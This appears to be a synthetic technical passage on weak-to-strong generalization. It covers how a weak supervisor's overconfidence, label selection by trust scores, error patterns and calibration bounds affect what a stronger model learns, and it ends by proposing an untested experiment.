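The trust scores in this experiment had an ECE of 0.14, the highest of all, yet 95% of the selected labels were correct. By contrast, when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on chess and applied it to general-knowledge questions, its scores were nearly calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.03, but nearly useless for choosing labels, with an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance.

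It is unclear how much of the ECE of 0.08 to 0.11 on Omni-MATH comes from calibrating on easier problems, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no ECE for the Qwen trust functions on held-out MATH problems. If the ECE on MATH was already 0.07, the harder problems added little.

### The tilt toward easier problems

The trust function mostly selected easy problems. The table shows how many labels the function kept at each Omni-MATH difficulty rating and what share were correct. A label counted as correct if its answer passed an automatic check, or if the check rejected it but a judge model judged it correct.

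| Difficulty rating | Problems in the pool | Kept from Qwen3-1.7B | Kept from Qwen3-4B | Kept from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (80% correct) | 223 (83%) | 261 (85%) |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (67%) | 122 (75%) | 146 (73%) |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (65%) | 41 (66%) | 44 (70%) |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 (19%) | 87 (45%) | 57 (42%) |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 (21%) | 70 (44%) | 53 (45%) |

Problems rated 4 or higher make up two thirds of the pool but only 12% to 29% of the selected labels. The few labels that the trust function selected on these problems were wrong more often than right, even though they ranked above thousands of rejected labels. This would happen if labels with the same trust score were less likely to be correct on hard problems. However, the selected labels on hard problems may also have had lower scores than those on easy problems, just high enough to be included.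 The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

Part of the benefit might therefore come from training on easier problems and not from the more accurate labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how human players do on them. They drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as those the trust function had selected. The table gives the accuracy of four Qwen3 models, in percent.

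| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, with the trust function's mix of difficulty | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Selected by the trust function | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |

The easier mix accounts for most of the smallest model's gain (2.7 of 3.3 points) and about a third of the next smallest's. It made the two largest models slightly worse, so their gains must come from something else, most likely the accuracy of the labels. The control is imperfect because a supervisor is usually right more often on easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the share of correct labels as comparable to that of the plain random draw, but if it was higher, the easier mix alone helps even less than the table suggests.

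Leaving hard questions out of the training data limits the damage from the weak supervisor's overconfidence on them, but it also gives the strong model little to learn from on those questions. Burns and colleagues found that chess models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles with true labels improved on average, but did no better, or slightly worse, on the hardest puzzles than before the training.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

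Uzunoğlu and colleagues also propose a way to choose a cut-off without treating the scores as probabilities. They take a small set of inputs with known answers and count the wrong labels among those above a candidate cut-off. If n labels are above it and a share r̂ of them is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit for the true error rate,

$$U=\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

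which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They then choose the lowest cut-off for which U is no more than the error rate they are willing to accept.

The chess test used 3,000 labeled puzzles, an accepted error rate of 10%, and a δ of 0.1. The chosen cut-off was 0.895, and about 474 of the puzzles were above it. The square root is then 0.049, so at most 5.1% of those labels can have been wrong. On new puzzles from the same collection, the error rate stayed below 10%.

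But the formula assumes a cut-off fixed in advance, and they searched through 3,000 candidates. When they corrected for the search, the lowest limit they could reach was 15.1%, so no cut-off qualified. They suggest comparing fewer cut-offs, or choosing the cut-off on one half of the labeled data and checking it on the other.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Suppose the trainers in the earlier example use 474 easy labels, of which 5% are wrong, while the true error rate in the pool is 14%. The upper limit is 9.9%, so the cut-off passes. With ten times as many easy labels, the limit would fall to 6.6%, which looks like a stronger guarantee but is further from the true rate. To get a valid limit, the trainers would need a random sample of the pool, including answers to its hard questions.

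### Which wrong labels the strong model learns

Wrong labels do not all do the same harm. Imagine a group of hard yes-or-no questions that the strong model recognizes as similar, and to which the answer is always yes. The supervisor says yes to 65% of them and no to the rest, without any pattern that the strong model could learn. With a confidence of 0.95 in each label, the average soft label for yes is

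$$0.65\times0.95+0.35\times0.05=0.635.$$

With the correct supervisor confidence of 0.65, the strong model's probability would be 0.545. The strong model answers yes in both cases, so the overconfidence does not reduce its accuracy. The overconfidence even moves the strong model's probability slightly closer to the truth.

The result is different if the strong model can predict when the supervisor makes a mistake. It then learns the mistake, with a probability of 0.95 or 0.65 depending on the calibration. This probability can change the strong model's answers when labels on easy and hard questions conflict. Suppose that 10 easy questions and 20 hard ones share a feature, and the right answer to all 30 is yes. The supervisor says yes to the easy ones and no to the hard ones. If the strong model treats them all alike, the average soft label for yes is 0.35 with the overconfident map, so it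 learns to say no. With 0.65 on the hard questions, the average would be 0.55 and it would learn to say yes.

Burns and colleagues have evidence that the pattern of errors matters this much. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, so the strong classifier could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it did hardly better than the supervisor. When they instead trained the strong classifier on true labels, flipped at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's, it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the supervisor's own, the strong classifier averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

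They also made several sets of labels for their usual language tasks, each with the same error rate as a weak model. They put the errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where a strong model trained on true labels was least or most confident. The PGR varied widely between these sets. With errors on the longest examples, the strong model learned the mistakes much faster than it learned those of a real weak model. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

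In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the question, so the strong model could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

Errors on hard questions are probably somewhere between random and systematic. A supervisor's mistakes may average out if it guesses when a problem is too long for it, but not if it always forgets the same step. In the second case, an overconfident label pushes the strong model harder toward that mistake. None of the calibration measures in the earlier sections can distinguish the two cases, because they measure how many labels are wrong, not whether the mistakes have a pattern.

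Trainers can also make the strong model depend less on the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra term in the loss, which amounts to replacing the soft label by a mixture,

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,s,$$

where s is 1 if the strong model currently agrees with the supervisor's answer and 0 if it does not. (They set the dividing line for s so that half of each batch counts as yes.) For their largest models α rose to 0.75. If such a model disagrees with a label, an overconfident 0.95 becomes a target of 0.24 and a correct 0.65 becomes 0.16. The effect of the miscalibration shrinks from 30 points to under 8, and both targets now favor the strong model's own answer.

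With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also helped little when the supervisor's answer was written into the question, with an average PGR of about 5%. The supervisors in these experiments were typically well calibrated, so it isn't known how well the method works when the supervisor is overconfident on hard questions. The method depends on the strong model being right at the start when it disagrees with the supervisor, which is least certain on hard questions.

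### The strong model's own confidence

Users of the strong model will want to know how far to rely on its answers, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows how much this depends on the form of the training labels. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities were well calibrated against the true data. When students learned only from the teacher's most likely answer, their confidence instead matched how often the teacher would give that answer. A strong model trained on plain labels, as is usual after a cut-off or a top-n selection, may therefore learn to predict its supervisor's answers instead of the correct ones.

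With soft labels, the strong model can inherit the supervisor's calibration error. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state a bound on how far the two models' calibration errors can differ. For two possible answers it becomes

$$|\text{ECE}_{\text{strong}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{weak}}|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}},$$

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, a measure of how different their probabilities are. Suppose the supervisor has a confidence of 0.95 on every hard question and is right on 65% of them, so its ECE is 0.30. If the strong model gives those answers a probability of 0.90, d is 0.017 and the bound puts its ECE between 0.17 and 0.43. If it gives them 0.80, the lower end of the range is already zero.

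Taken literally, the bound can fail. Suppose a supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question and "yes" is right half the time, so the supervisor is perfectly calibrated. The strong model gives "yes" 0.51 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. The models differ by 0.01 on each question, and the bound limits the strong model's ECE to 0.014. But the strong model's preferred answer is always right and its confidence is always 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49. The bound holds if, on each question, the two models' confidence levels correspond to the same accuracy. A strong model meets this condition if it copies its supervisor's mistakes, but not if it has learned to correct them.

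Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, on picking the more harmless of two replies. Larger strong models tended to have a higher ECE. Training them for longer on the weak labels lowered both their accuracy and their ECE towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model even became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which was right 91% of the time.

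The longer training improved calibration here because the supervisors were well calibrated. The two smallest models had learned from true labels in the same dataset, and their ECE was below 0.05. By the same reasoning, longer training on an overconfident supervisor's labels should make the strong model more overconfident, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

A student model does not always inherit its teacher's overconfidence. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained image classifiers on a teacher's outputs for mixup images, which blend two training images. One teacher, a ResNet, was accurate but clearly overconfident, and its student was better calibrated and no less accurate. Blending makes many images ambiguous and so discourages extreme probabilities. But it may lower confidence on easy and hard images alike, which would not restore the difference in confidence between them.

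### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared a strong model trained with confidence calibrated on easy examples with one trained on the raw confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues came closest, but they kept the n labels with the highest confidence, and recalibrating with a single increasing map would not change which labels those are. They also used true answers from Omni-MATH to decide how many labels to keep. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) studies in theory how calibration error on the source data shifts what the student learns, and proves that under certain conditions its iterative method does better than calibrating once and then training. But calibration there seems to mean correcting a teacher's bias in general, not only its confidence.

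A fairly simple, direct test would be to train strong models on one supervisor's labels for one pool, using four versions of the confidence: raw, adjusted by a map fitted on easy examples, adjusted by a map fitted on hard ones, and the same for every label. A team would train with each version once using soft labels and once using a fixed cut-off, then measure accuracy and overconfidence separately on easy and hard test questions. A top-n version would be a useful check, because in that case the raw confidence and the two maps should give the same result apart from training randomness.

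The test would need many hard questions with reliable answers. If two strong models are each about 70% accurate, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between them takes roughly 4,000 questions, or fewer if both tend to fail on the same ones. The 603 college-level questions in the experiments by Hase and colleagues would be enough to detect only differences of about 5 points or more.
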